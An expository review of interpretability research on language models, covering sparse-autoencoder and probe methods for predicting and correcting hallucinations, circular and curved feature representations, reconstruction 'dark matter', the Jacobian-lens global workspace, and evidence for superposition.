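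Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei therefore groups it with Gemma and Claude, but a high refusal rate alone does not show whether the model refuses by default or whether something triggers each refusal. Differences in fine-tuning are a plausible cause of the differences between models. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, also mentions training data that encouraged refusals. Kazei found no step like Meta's in the report on Qwen3.

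## Can features predict and correct confident false answers?

A latent that is active on wrong answers may predict errors without causing them, and changing it may shift the model's preference between answers without making the answer right. Research on hallucination often fails to distinguish between predicting errors, shifting the model's preference, and correcting its answers. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer a score of 9 and the right one a score of 6, and picks the higher. A latent that is active on hard questions may predict this error well. If the latent adds 1 to both scores, removing it leaves the wrong answer ahead by 3. If it adds 1 only to the wrong answer, removing it cuts the lead to 2, and the model still answers wrongly. An edit big enough to reverse the order would correct this answer, but it might also make some right answers wrong.

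### Latents that signal a coming error

Besides latents for familiar and unfamiliar names, Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that distinguish wrong answers from right ones before the model gives them. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, and left out questions it declined to answer. For each latent, they compared its average value at a token just before right answers with its average just before wrong ones. They chose the latent that separated the two most consistently across films, cities and songs.

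On new questions, this latent had an AUC of 0.73, meaning that it ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one 73% of the time. In ordinary text, it is active where a writer says, for example, that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". So the model seems to represent that information is missing and to answer anyway. But the signal is far from reliable, and this experiment tested only prediction, not correction.

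Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a stronger detector from latents of Gemma 2 9B. To choose layers, they measured how far the latents' values on an answer were from their average on true answers. On this measure, the gap between false and true answers grew about twentyfold from layer 23 to layer 35. Part of the growth may simply reflect larger activations in later layers, because the measure does not correct for size. Within these layers, they calculated each latent's direct contribution to the wrong answer's lead:

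zᵢ × aᵢ · (u_wrong − u_right)

Here zᵢ and aᵢ are again the latent's value and atom, and the two u vectors are the directions the model uses to compute the two answers' scores. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 latents with the largest average contributions and trained a linear classifier on them.

HalluSAE's classifier had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out questions from HaluEval, the dataset used for training, and 0.80 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions it had not seen. HaloScope, a detector that uses whole activations instead of latents, scored 0.84 and 0.79. The advantage of using latents was therefore 0.09 on HaluEval but only 0.01 on TriviaQA. An appendix gives HalluSAE's TriviaQA score as 0.84, which would make the second difference 0.05.

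Chen and colleagues describe these latents as driving hallucinations, but they report no experiment that changes one. The formula covers only the direct path to the output and omits anything later layers do. They also highlight four latents with recognisable error patterns, such as one that is active when the model wrongly gives the year as 1993. They picked latents whose strongest activations were on false answers, so the close match with errors is not independent evidence.

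### Answers that the documents do not support

Many systems retrieve documents and have a language model answer from them. An answer is unfaithful if the documents contradict it or do not support it, even if it is true. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, a detector for unfaithful answers. RAGLens takes each latent's highest value in the answer and keeps the 1,000 latents that are most informative about human labels of faithfulness. For each of these latents, it learns a curve that maps the latent's value to a contribution to the risk that the answer is unfaithful, then adds up the contributions.

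With Llama 2 7B, RAGLens had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.88 on two datasets, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best earlier method. Its lead was smaller with Llama 2 13B, where its AUCs were 0.90 and 0.86, compared with 0.85 and 0.84. RAGLens transferred poorly when it was trained only on summaries from older models, scoring 0.53 on a more varied dataset, barely better than guessing. When it was trained on the varied dataset, it scored 0.80 on the summaries.

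Xiong and colleagues also replaced the latents with raw coordinates of the activations. The two did about equally well with many inputs, but the latents did better with few, especially on datasets with a single task. The main benefit of the dictionary is therefore a short list of signals that a person can inspect.

One of these signals, a latent in Llama 3.1 8B, is active just before the model invents numbers and dates. In one example, the document gave no age, but the answer had reached the words "at the age of". The model invented an age of 25 when the latent was set to zero and 30 when it was set to −20. Setting it to 20 made the model write "an unspecified age". The latent works more like a warning than a cause, because removing it did not prevent the invention and amplifying it produced caution. This example does not show how often the intervention succeeds. Other latents become active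 only once the model is writing the invented detail, which is too late to prevent it.

Xiong and colleagues tried to correct answers with written feedback instead, telling Llama 2 7B which parts of its answer the detector had flagged and asking for a revision. Human raters found unsupported content in 71% of a sample of 45 original answers and 56% of the revisions. When GPT-4o judged all 450 answers, the drop was smaller, from 38% to 34%. They did not compare these revisions with ones made without the detector's feedback, so a second attempt alone may account for some of the improvement.

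### Screening latents on multiple-choice questions

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested prediction, influence and correction separately. They gave the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B multiple-choice questions from eight datasets on common sense, science, medicine, popular misconceptions and other subjects, using three prompt formats and four answer orders. They took latents from two layers of each model, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

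An answer counted as confidently wrong if the model gave a wrong letter at least 70% of the probability shared among the available letters. On average across the datasets, the 1B model was right 43.8% of the time and confidently wrong 52.0% of the time, while the 4B model was right 58.6% of the time and confidently wrong 39.3% of the time. More than nine in ten of each model's wrong answers were therefore confident.

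The researchers then trained classifiers on up to 1,000 latents to distinguish confidently wrong answers from confidently right ones. The results depended on where in the text they read the latents:

| Where the latents were read | Average AUC for confident errors |
|---|---|
| Question | 0.57 |
| Answer options | 0.72 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.74 |
| Reasoning written by the model | 0.78 |
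| Text of the correct option | 0.84 |

The last row requires knowing the right answer, so it could not serve as a warning. Some of the written reasoning also came after the answer. At the last token of the prompt, the AUC ranged from 0.65 on a fact-checking dataset to 0.91 on HaluEval, where each question came with a passage and only two options. The low score for the question alone suggests that these latents mostly reflect how the model compares the options rather than whether it has learned the subject.

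A latent can also predict errors by tracking the form of the test. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore scored each latent on four possible artefacts:

- **Answer letter:** whether its value depends on which letter is correct.
- **Prompt format:** whether its value depends on the template.
- **Answer order:** whether its value changes when the same options appear in a different order.
- **Text:** whether its value follows the topic, the length or other surface properties of the text.

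Each score is a latent's percentile among the latents tested in the same setting, and a latent fails if any of its scores is above 0.80. For example, a latent fails if it depends on the answer letter more strongly than 90% of the others do.

The researchers also adapted HalluSAE to this test, using its formula to select latents at the last token. The resulting classifiers used 711 latents, of which 679 (95.5%) failed the screen in every setting where a classifier used them. The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers built from random active latents. Information about errors seems to be spread over many latents, and the formula added little. However, the adaptation did not repeat HalluSAE's search for the best layers, and it used smaller models.

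The screen ranks latents against each other, so many would fail even if every artefact were weak. If the four percentiles were independent, 59% of latents (1 − 0.8⁴) would fail in a given setting. The screen could also remove a real cause of errors. If a model answers wrongly because it prefers option A, a latent for that preference may fail because it depends on the letter or order of the options. The 95.5% failure rate is good evidence that HalluSAE's latents are unusually sensitive to the form of the test, but it does not show that the failing latents are unrelated to errors.

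### Moving an answer without correcting it

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested the influence of 55 latents that predicted errors, passed the screen and had strong direct effects on the answer scores. They changed one latent at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They then measured the change in the margin, the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. They used random active latents as a control.

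| Latents | Place of the edit | Average size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question or options | 0.187 | 0.19% | 0.16% |
| Random | Question or options | 0.146 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| Selected | Last token | 0.154 | 0.16% | 0.72% |
| Random | Last token | 0.237 | 0.35% | 0.46% |
| Adapted HalluSAE | Last token | 1.760 | 0.33% | 0.42% |

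In the question and the options, editing the selected latents moved the margin more and corrected more wrong answers than editing random ones. Both differences were larger than chance would readily explain. But only 35 edits, about one in 530, corrected a wrong answer, and 36 made a correct answer wrong. The 35 corrections came from 14 latent-prompt pairs, because the researchers tried five edits on each pair. When they adjusted for the size of the edits and other differences, the selected latents' advantage in moving the margin remained clear only for edits to the options.

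The direction of the effect was also unstable. When the researchers changed the prompt format or answer order, the selected latents were not detectably better than random ones at keeping the same direction of effect. An edit that helps with one version of a question may therefore hurt with another. Stronger edits had larger effects on average, but the effect grew steadily with strength in only 52% of pairings.

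Editing the HalluSAE latents moved the margin about seven times as far as editing random latents, but didn't correct more answers. This can happen when the model is confidently wrong. If the wrong answer of two leads by 8, an edit that moves the margin by 1.76 in the right direction leaves it ahead by 6.24, and the right answer's probability rises only from 0.03% to 0.2%. The actual shift was, on average, slightly away from the right answer. The comparison is also uneven, because a typical HalluSAE latent was active on 58% of prompts and a typical random one on about 0.1%.

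These results are strong evidence against the idea that changing a single latent that predicts errors will correct them. Changing many latents together might still work, and larger models might behave differently.

### Linear probes on raw activations

Detecting errors does not require a dictionary. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes on raw activations to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by searching the web and marking which entities in long answers had support. These labels are noisy. In a test with planted errors, the labeling procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

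On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe detected invented entities with an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small LoRA matrices reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. At a threshold that flagged 10% of supported entities, the linear probe caught 65% of invented ones. If one entity in five were invented, the probe would give 130 correct warnings and 80 false alarms per 1,000 entities.

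Obeso and colleagues show that plain probes work on long answers, in line with the strong results of probes on other known concepts. The LoRA version of the probes also worked almost as well on text written by other models. The signal may therefore partly reflect whether a statement looks plausible to the model reading it, and is probably not only a trace of the writer's own guessing. The study did not test SAE latents on the same answers, so it does not show which method detects errors better.

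A probe can also stop a false answer without correcting it. On short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Replacing its answer with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score was too high made the remaining answers more accurate. But reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones.

### Guesses, misconceptions and unused knowledge

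Latents are most useful for explaining guesses, where the model lacks the fact but answers anyway. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names helped explain why the model did not decline, but not why it chose a particular wrong answer. The uncertainty latent in Gemma and the latent for unsupported numbers in Llama can flag some guesses. Changing a latent cannot supply a fact the model never learned, so at best the model will refuse or give a vaguer answer.

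For misconceptions, the evidence supports using features to flag errors, but not to correct them. TruthfulQA, one dataset in the multiple-choice audit, includes popular false beliefs among its answer options. Gemma 3 4B was confidently wrong on 48.5% of these questions. Latents at the last prompt token distinguished confident errors from confident right answers with an average AUC of 0.73 across both models. Some of these errors may be guesses or responses to the format rather than learned beliefs. No experiment here traced a misconception to particular latents.

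Errors on facts that the model knows are a separate problem, and they can be just as confident. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a child wanting help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. In 10% to 40% of these errors, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

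On trivia questions, the confident errors of the chat version of Mistral 7B overlapped by 36% between two settings, compared with 8% for random selections of errors, so they were not just noise. The model may sometimes have been imitating a mediocre student in the setting that described a student who only needs to pass a test, but the child's request contains no such hint. Methods that decline when the model is uncertain miss these errors, and a latent that tracks uncertainty would probably miss them too, although Simhi and colleagues did not test latents. The closest test is Che and Li's experiment with rare aliases, where copying the known-entity latent did not help the model retrieve facts it had.

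## Where do straight directions and sparse sums fail?

A sparse autoencoder describes every activation as a short sum of fixed atoms. This commits it to four assumptions about the network's features:

- A feature points in the same direction whatever its value.
- One number is enough to give that value.
- Only a few features are active at once.
- Each layer makes sense without the others.

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders relax the last assumption by sharing latents between layers. The other three assumptions can also fail, and someone who examines latents one at a time may then see only part of a feature.

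### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one number. They count a pair of numbers as a single feature only if no rotation can split it into two independent features, or into two that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be split into independent features, and dog breeds can be split into features that are never active together, because only one breed is present at a time. A position on a circle can't be split in either way, because each coordinate limits the other and both are nonzero at most points.

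The researchers searched for such features by sorting the atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and rebuilding activations from one cluster at a time. In layer 7, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th in a test of how hard they were to split. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable clusters.

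To test whether models use the circle or only produce it as a by-product, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama solved 29 and 143. The researchers then edited the activation on the day's token, replacing its position on the circle with that of another day and setting the rest to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did, so the circle alone was enough for these models to identify the day in the question.

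The circle found by clustering atoms also worked. In Mistral's layer 8, it was slightly less effective than a circle fitted with labels, but it worked better when applied to other layers. At layer 6, intervening with the layer 8 cluster put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.32 on average, while the circle fitted with labels at layer 8 had almost no effect.

A circle lies in a plane, so two straight directions are enough to describe it. The experiment therefore refutes the assumption that one number per feature is enough, but an activation can still be a sum of features if each has its own small flat subspace. Engels and colleagues agree, and they added a note saying so after an earlier version of their paper started a debate about the word "linear".

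### Adding months without the circle of months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not do the arithmetic on the circle by turning six steps from August.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that copied part of an activation between prompts. The researchers located a small subspace that holds the result at layer 18 and copied its contents from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. The model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14 rather than 2, in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too high by exactly 100). If it had added on a circle of twelve months, 2 and 14 would have been the same point. The copied sum was often right even when the model had named the wrong month,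 as it did for twenty months after October. The researchers could not reliably find the circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons write to other circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or more steps. On the circle of period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share a position. So the model does compute with two-dimensional features, but these features represent numbers in general rather than months. Steering with these circles required scaling them to ten times their normal size, which suggests that they are only part of the mechanism.

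These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the day or month the model took from the question but did not test how it did the sum.

### Seven points or a continuous ring?

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes this interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, naming an hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

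They then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A step of the same size away from the plane of the circle, in a direction taken from "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day in a direction outside that plane.

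Sentences that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to the line for one of the two days. In web text, activations formed seven clusters once a shift common to all seven days was removed. This shift came from the preceding words and caused most of the wide scatter in the original activations.

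Another test moved an early activation steadily around the circle and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each day and large between days. Part of this pattern comes from the model's output scores for the names of the days. The day of the week also has only seven possible values, so the result may not hold for colour or temperature.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, weekdays are an easy case for a sparse autoencoder. Seven atoms can reproduce seven points exactly, and a lower latent value can represent uncertainty. The list of latents omits only the order of the days, which the angles between the atoms encode.

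### What it costs to tile a circle

A feature that takes every value on a circle is harder to represent. Suppose a dictionary covers a circle of radius one with N evenly spaced atoms, and only one latent may be active at a time. The worst point lies halfway between two atoms, at an angle of π/N from each. The best coefficient for the nearest atom is then cos(π/N), which leaves a squared error of

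sin²(π/N)

| Atoms | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

With eight atoms, the reconstruction loses up to 15% of the squared length of a point on the circle, and with sixteen it loses up to 4%. Doubling the number of atoms cuts this error to about a quarter. A surface with two coordinates, such as hue and lightness, would need roughly the square of the number of atoms that the circle needs for the same accuracy.

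If two latents can be active at once, four atoms pointing up, down, left and right can reproduce every point on the circle exactly. But using one atom aligned with a point incurs a smaller L1 penalty than combining two perpendicular atoms, so training tends to produce many narrow latents instead. Each is active on one stretch of the circle, and none of them represents the angle.

### Curves that dictionaries break up

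Counting gives a more natural example of a continuous quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee and colleagues, which appeared on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, studies how a language model keeps track of the number of characters in a line of text. The activation follows a curve as the count rises. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly with more dimensions.)

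A curve could be useful here because it allows a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates to be highest at a particular count, such as 40 characters. Later parts of the network can then pick out that length with a simple readout. If the count lay along a straight line, any such sum would rise or fall steadily with the count, so it could not peak at 40.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how dictionaries handle such shapes. They distinguish two ways a dictionary can succeed. It can use a small fixed group of latents whose atoms span the whole shape, as four atoms span the plane of a circle, or it can tile the shape with latents that each respond to a small part.

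In artificial data with 48 known shapes, a TopK autoencoder came closest to representing each shape with a small, fixed group of latents when about four latents were active. With fewer active, it shared latents between unrelated shapes, and with more, many overlapping latents were active for each point. The choice of L0, the number of active latents, therefore affects both how many features a dictionary describes and how it divides them up.

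The researchers then trained five designs (ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept only dictionaries that explained over 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the shape the latents reproduced. This share kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the dictionaries did not use small fixed groups. The latents did not tile the shapes neatly either. In the case of calendar years, some latents were active on years with the same last digit, while others followed the decade. The researchers call this mixture "dilution".

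Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features explain several disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Different training runs could place latents at different points along the same curve, which would make the latents look unstable. Steering with one latent could push an activation off the curve. Both effects are likely for concepts such as temperature, but curvature does not obviously explain the many unstable latents in GPT-2 that respond to punctuation or word fragments.

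It is also unclear how many of the shapes are continuous inside the model. Bhalla and colleagues showed that outputs change smoothly when an activation moves from "Wednesday" to "Thursday". But Gupta and colleagues found that the change can look smooth when the activation is moved in a layer near the output, even if the same movement in an early layer makes the output change in steps.

### Dictionaries made of groups

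One remedy is to keep an ordinary dictionary and sort its latents into groups afterwards. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions, but this can miss a shape whose atoms are at right angles or cover distant parts of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by when they are active. Their method estimates a coupling for each pair of latents, controlling for how often each latent is active and for its links to all the others. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if each tends to exclude the other. Latents that cover different stretches of a curve should have strong negative couplings, because only one stretch is relevant at a time.

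In a test with only three latents per concept, couplings separated the latents for colours, days and temperature, while the similarity of their atoms did not. Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the method also found a group that the researchers had not been looking for, for degrees of measurement error in scientific text. They still describe the method as a workaround, because a latent that belongs to several shapes blurs the groups.

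Another possibility is to build the groups into training. If two latents z₁ and z₂ form a block, the penalty can be the length of the block's code:

√(z₁² + z₂²)

For a circle of radius one, the penalty is 1 at every angle, the same as for a single atom pointing in the right direction, so replacing the block with many narrow latents does not lower it. However, researchers must choose the block size in advance, and a block of two cannot represent a shape that needs three dimensions.

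Other designs change what a latent can respond to. Bilinear autoencoders use products of pairs of coordinates, so one latent can compute x² + y² and respond equally to every point on a circle. Temporal sparse autoencoders use the order of the text, since neighbouring tokens usually share a subject. Bhalla and colleagues know of both designs but conclude that the field still lacks a method whose basic unit is a curve or surface.

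### The part that dictionaries leave out

Dictionaries fail to reconstruct part of each activation, which Engels calls dark matter. A curve fitted to the errors of dictionaries of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B levels off at 18.6% of the variance, so by extrapolation that much would remain unexplained however many latents the dictionary had. This floor depends on how many latents may be active at once, because with enough of them active a dictionary could reproduce any activation.

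A linear function of the original activation predicts a large share of what a dictionary fails to reconstruct, and dictionaries of every size and sparsity do poorly on largely the same tokens. Engels suspects that dictionaries miss dense features, which are active on most inputs and so violate the assumption that few features are active at once. The position latents in DINOv2 that were active throughout the dataset are a known example.

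The consistency of the badly reconstructed tokens is more informative than the predictability of the error, because the error can be predictable even when no feature is missing. For example, if a dictionary returned 90% of every activation, the error would be exactly one tenth of the activation, and a linear function would predict it perfectly.

The reconstruction error could also contain effects of combinations, such as "surprise" meaning one thing with "birthday" and another with "diagnosis". Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested this by training a second model to predict the error from the latents and products of pairs of latents. On layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, this reduced the error by 23.4%, but 95.5% of the reduction came from the latents themselves. The products removed only about 1% of the original error.

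The linear part is not evidence for a new kind of structure, because a decoder already adds up latents with fixed weights, and a linear correction from the same latents only changes the atoms. The correction would not have helped if the decoder had already been the best possible one for those latents. The test used only the 250 largest latents of an autoencoder trained with 1,024 active, which may explain why the decoder fitted poorly.

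When Claflin trained all the components together, the error was 0.162, which is 41.3% lower than the 0.275 for a sparse autoencoder alone. The size of this gain is hard to judge because the same paper gives a reconstruction loss of 0.136 for another autoencoder with 50,000 latents.

### Why measures of dark matter do not add up

Several published figures on what dictionaries miss have different denominators, so they cannot be added together or used to rank dictionaries. The floor of 0.186 is a share of the variance at one place in Gemma. The completeness score of 0.80 for a cross-layer transcoder means that error nodes supply 20% of the input to important nodes in one attribution graph. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary lacked latents for about 40% of London boroughs.

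Even at a single layer, the share of variance a dictionary explains can be a poor guide to how well it captures what affects the output. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 81 and 19, and only the second affects the output. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first coordinate explains 81% of the variance but loses everything relevant to the output, while one that reconstructs only the second explains 19% and loses nothing relevant.

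Reconstruction errors also change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size do. Claflin found about three times as much change, in line with an earlier result of 2 to 4.5 times. The effect also depends on the rest of the network. When Engels kept a dictionary fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it, the damage to the model's predictions fell by 30% to 55%.

### A small component with large effects

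In July 2026, Anthropic published an extreme case of this mismatch between variance and effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, builds a dictionary from the model's vocabulary. For each word, it asks how a small change to an activation would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. The direction for word t is

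vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

where uₜ is the direction that the model uses to score the word at the end of the network. The matrix J describes how changes at the chosen layer affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

To code an activation, a search picks a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and adds them with positive weights. The sum is the activation's "J-space" component, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of activations. The method also uses a sparse dictionary, but its atoms are derived from their effects on output rather than trained for reconstruction.

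The main experiment used directions for whole concepts. For each concept, the researchers recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component typically held 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance. They then asked Claude to choose something from a category, such as a sport, and swapped one concept for another before it answered.

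| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

Two features of this test favour the J-space component. First, its atoms were chosen for their effect on words, and the test measures which word comes out. Second, the researchers rescaled all changes to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance is originally only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling enlarged it almost four times as much. The results therefore compare the effects of equal-sized changes, not each part's share of the normal effect.

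In a further, more convincing control, the researchers repeated the remainder's swap but held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, and the 5% fell to zero. The remainder's small effect on the answer must therefore have passed through J-space in later layers.

Another test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, the researchers derived directions for the intermediate step without using the lens. Swapping only the J-space component produced the answer for the new intermediate step 61% of the time, although this component held 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and 6% of the time when the J-space values were held fixed.

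The small component does not control everything the model does. In a version of the character-counting task, Claude continued a passage with lines of limited width. Swapping J-lens values in the forties for values in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. But when Claude was asked how many characters a line had, the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The information used for line breaks evidently does not pass through the small component. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before when the most active J-space contents were removed, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

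In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda reports replicating the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, however, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Nanda also expects the lens to produce false positives and to miss concepts that have no single token, such as the number twenty-two in models that split it into digits.

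*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested steering in 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens direction halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, it did so for 52% of the words at the halfway point and 98.7% in a later layer. This confirms that the directions promote their words, a weaker claim than saying that a small component carries most of a concept's effect.

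The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a less successful attempt. With small values removed, the lens seemed to beat a simpler method at 7 of 11 layers. But its top results across all the prompts were only nine different tokens, all generic filler. The post attributes this to a few coordinates of GPT-2 with unusually large values.

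## Do trained networks store features in superposition?

Most sparse dictionaries have many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues chose this design because they believed an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do this when features are rare enough. This is harder to show in language and vision models, because nobody has a list of their features. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its best-known examples.

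### Compound words and missing curve detectors

Some of the most direct evidence from language models concerns compound words. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched Pythia models for neurons that recognise compounds such as "social security". Single neurons recognised compounds poorly because each also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of several neurons identified them well.

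Superposition would explain this. English has far more such phrases than a layer has neurons, and two of them rarely occur at the same token. A layer of 2,000 neurons contains about 1.3 billion sets of three neurons, so each phrase can have its own set even if every neuron belongs to many sets.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The autoencoders' features included curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron seemed to cover. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

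Superposition should also affect the weights. If many features share the dimensions of the residual stream, there will be large weights between unrelated latents, like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku between latents that are never active together. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers had attributed these weights to interference without further evidence.

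### Why this is not yet a count

These results show that features do not line up with neurons, but not that there are more features than dimensions. The same misalignment can also occur when features lie along perpendicular directions that are rotated away from the neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds two other causes, nonlinear representations and representations composed of parts without separate features. Shi and colleagues review another, in which training happens to put several features on one neuron even though the layer has enough neurons to represent them separately.

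The evidence from vision has similar gaps. A curve oriented halfway between the preferred orientations of two neurons could activate both, and a dictionary could give that combination its own latent even if the layer stores no extra feature. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explain the older image classifier AlexNet better than neurons do. But principal components are perpendicular and cannot outnumber the dimensions, so this result supports the idea that features are rotated away from the neurons more than it supports superposition.

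Shi and colleagues propose counting the features that a single decoder can recover to a stated accuracy and dividing by the number of dimensions. A result above 1 would show that the layer holds more features than dimensions. For a layer with 2,048 dimensions, that requires at least 2,049 known features. The 12 million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary are not a count of features, because several latents can split one feature among them.

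Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to estimate the number from a dictionary's activity. They take each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and calculate

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 4 if four latents have equal shares, and close to 1 if one latent accounts for nearly everything. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy models, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. In Pythia-70M, it peaked in the early MLP layers, which fits the evidence on compound words.

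But the estimate depends on the dictionary. If 32 equally active latents each cover a different part of a circle, F is 32, even though two dimensions are enough to represent the circle. The formula would then give sixteen features per dimension where there is no superposition. Agreement with toy models does not rule out this error in language models, whose features may be continuous or split across latents.

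### When overlap helps

The usual account treats overlap as a cost, so a network should keep its feature directions as close to perpendicular as it can. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that this changes when features tend to occur together. If a network reads feature i along the same direction wᵢ that it uses to store it, the result is

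‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ

where the sum, over all the other features, is the interference.

In the simplest case, two features always have the same value f and share one dimension. If both directions are 1/√2, reading feature 1 gives f/2 from the feature itself and f/2 from interference by its partner, which add up to f. The network needs no ReLU to remove this interference because it makes the reading correct. More generally, if the features vary along no more directions than the network has dimensions, the best linear code makes the interference equal to (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, the difference between fᵢ and the feature's own contribution to the reading.

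Two features that never differ are arguably one feature, but the benefit remains when they sometimes differ. Suppose each of two features equals 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 otherwise. The network can give them the same direction and use the linear readout above, or give them opposite directions and use a ReLU, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂. With the shared direction, the error is 0.5 whenever exactly one feature is active, because the readout gives one half for both. With opposite directions, the error is 2 whenever both are active.

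| Both active | Exactly one active | Average error, same direction | Average error, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 18% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 8% of inputs | 4% | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The two codes do equally well when both features are active on about 3.3% of inputs. The shared direction also needs smaller weights, so weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours it.

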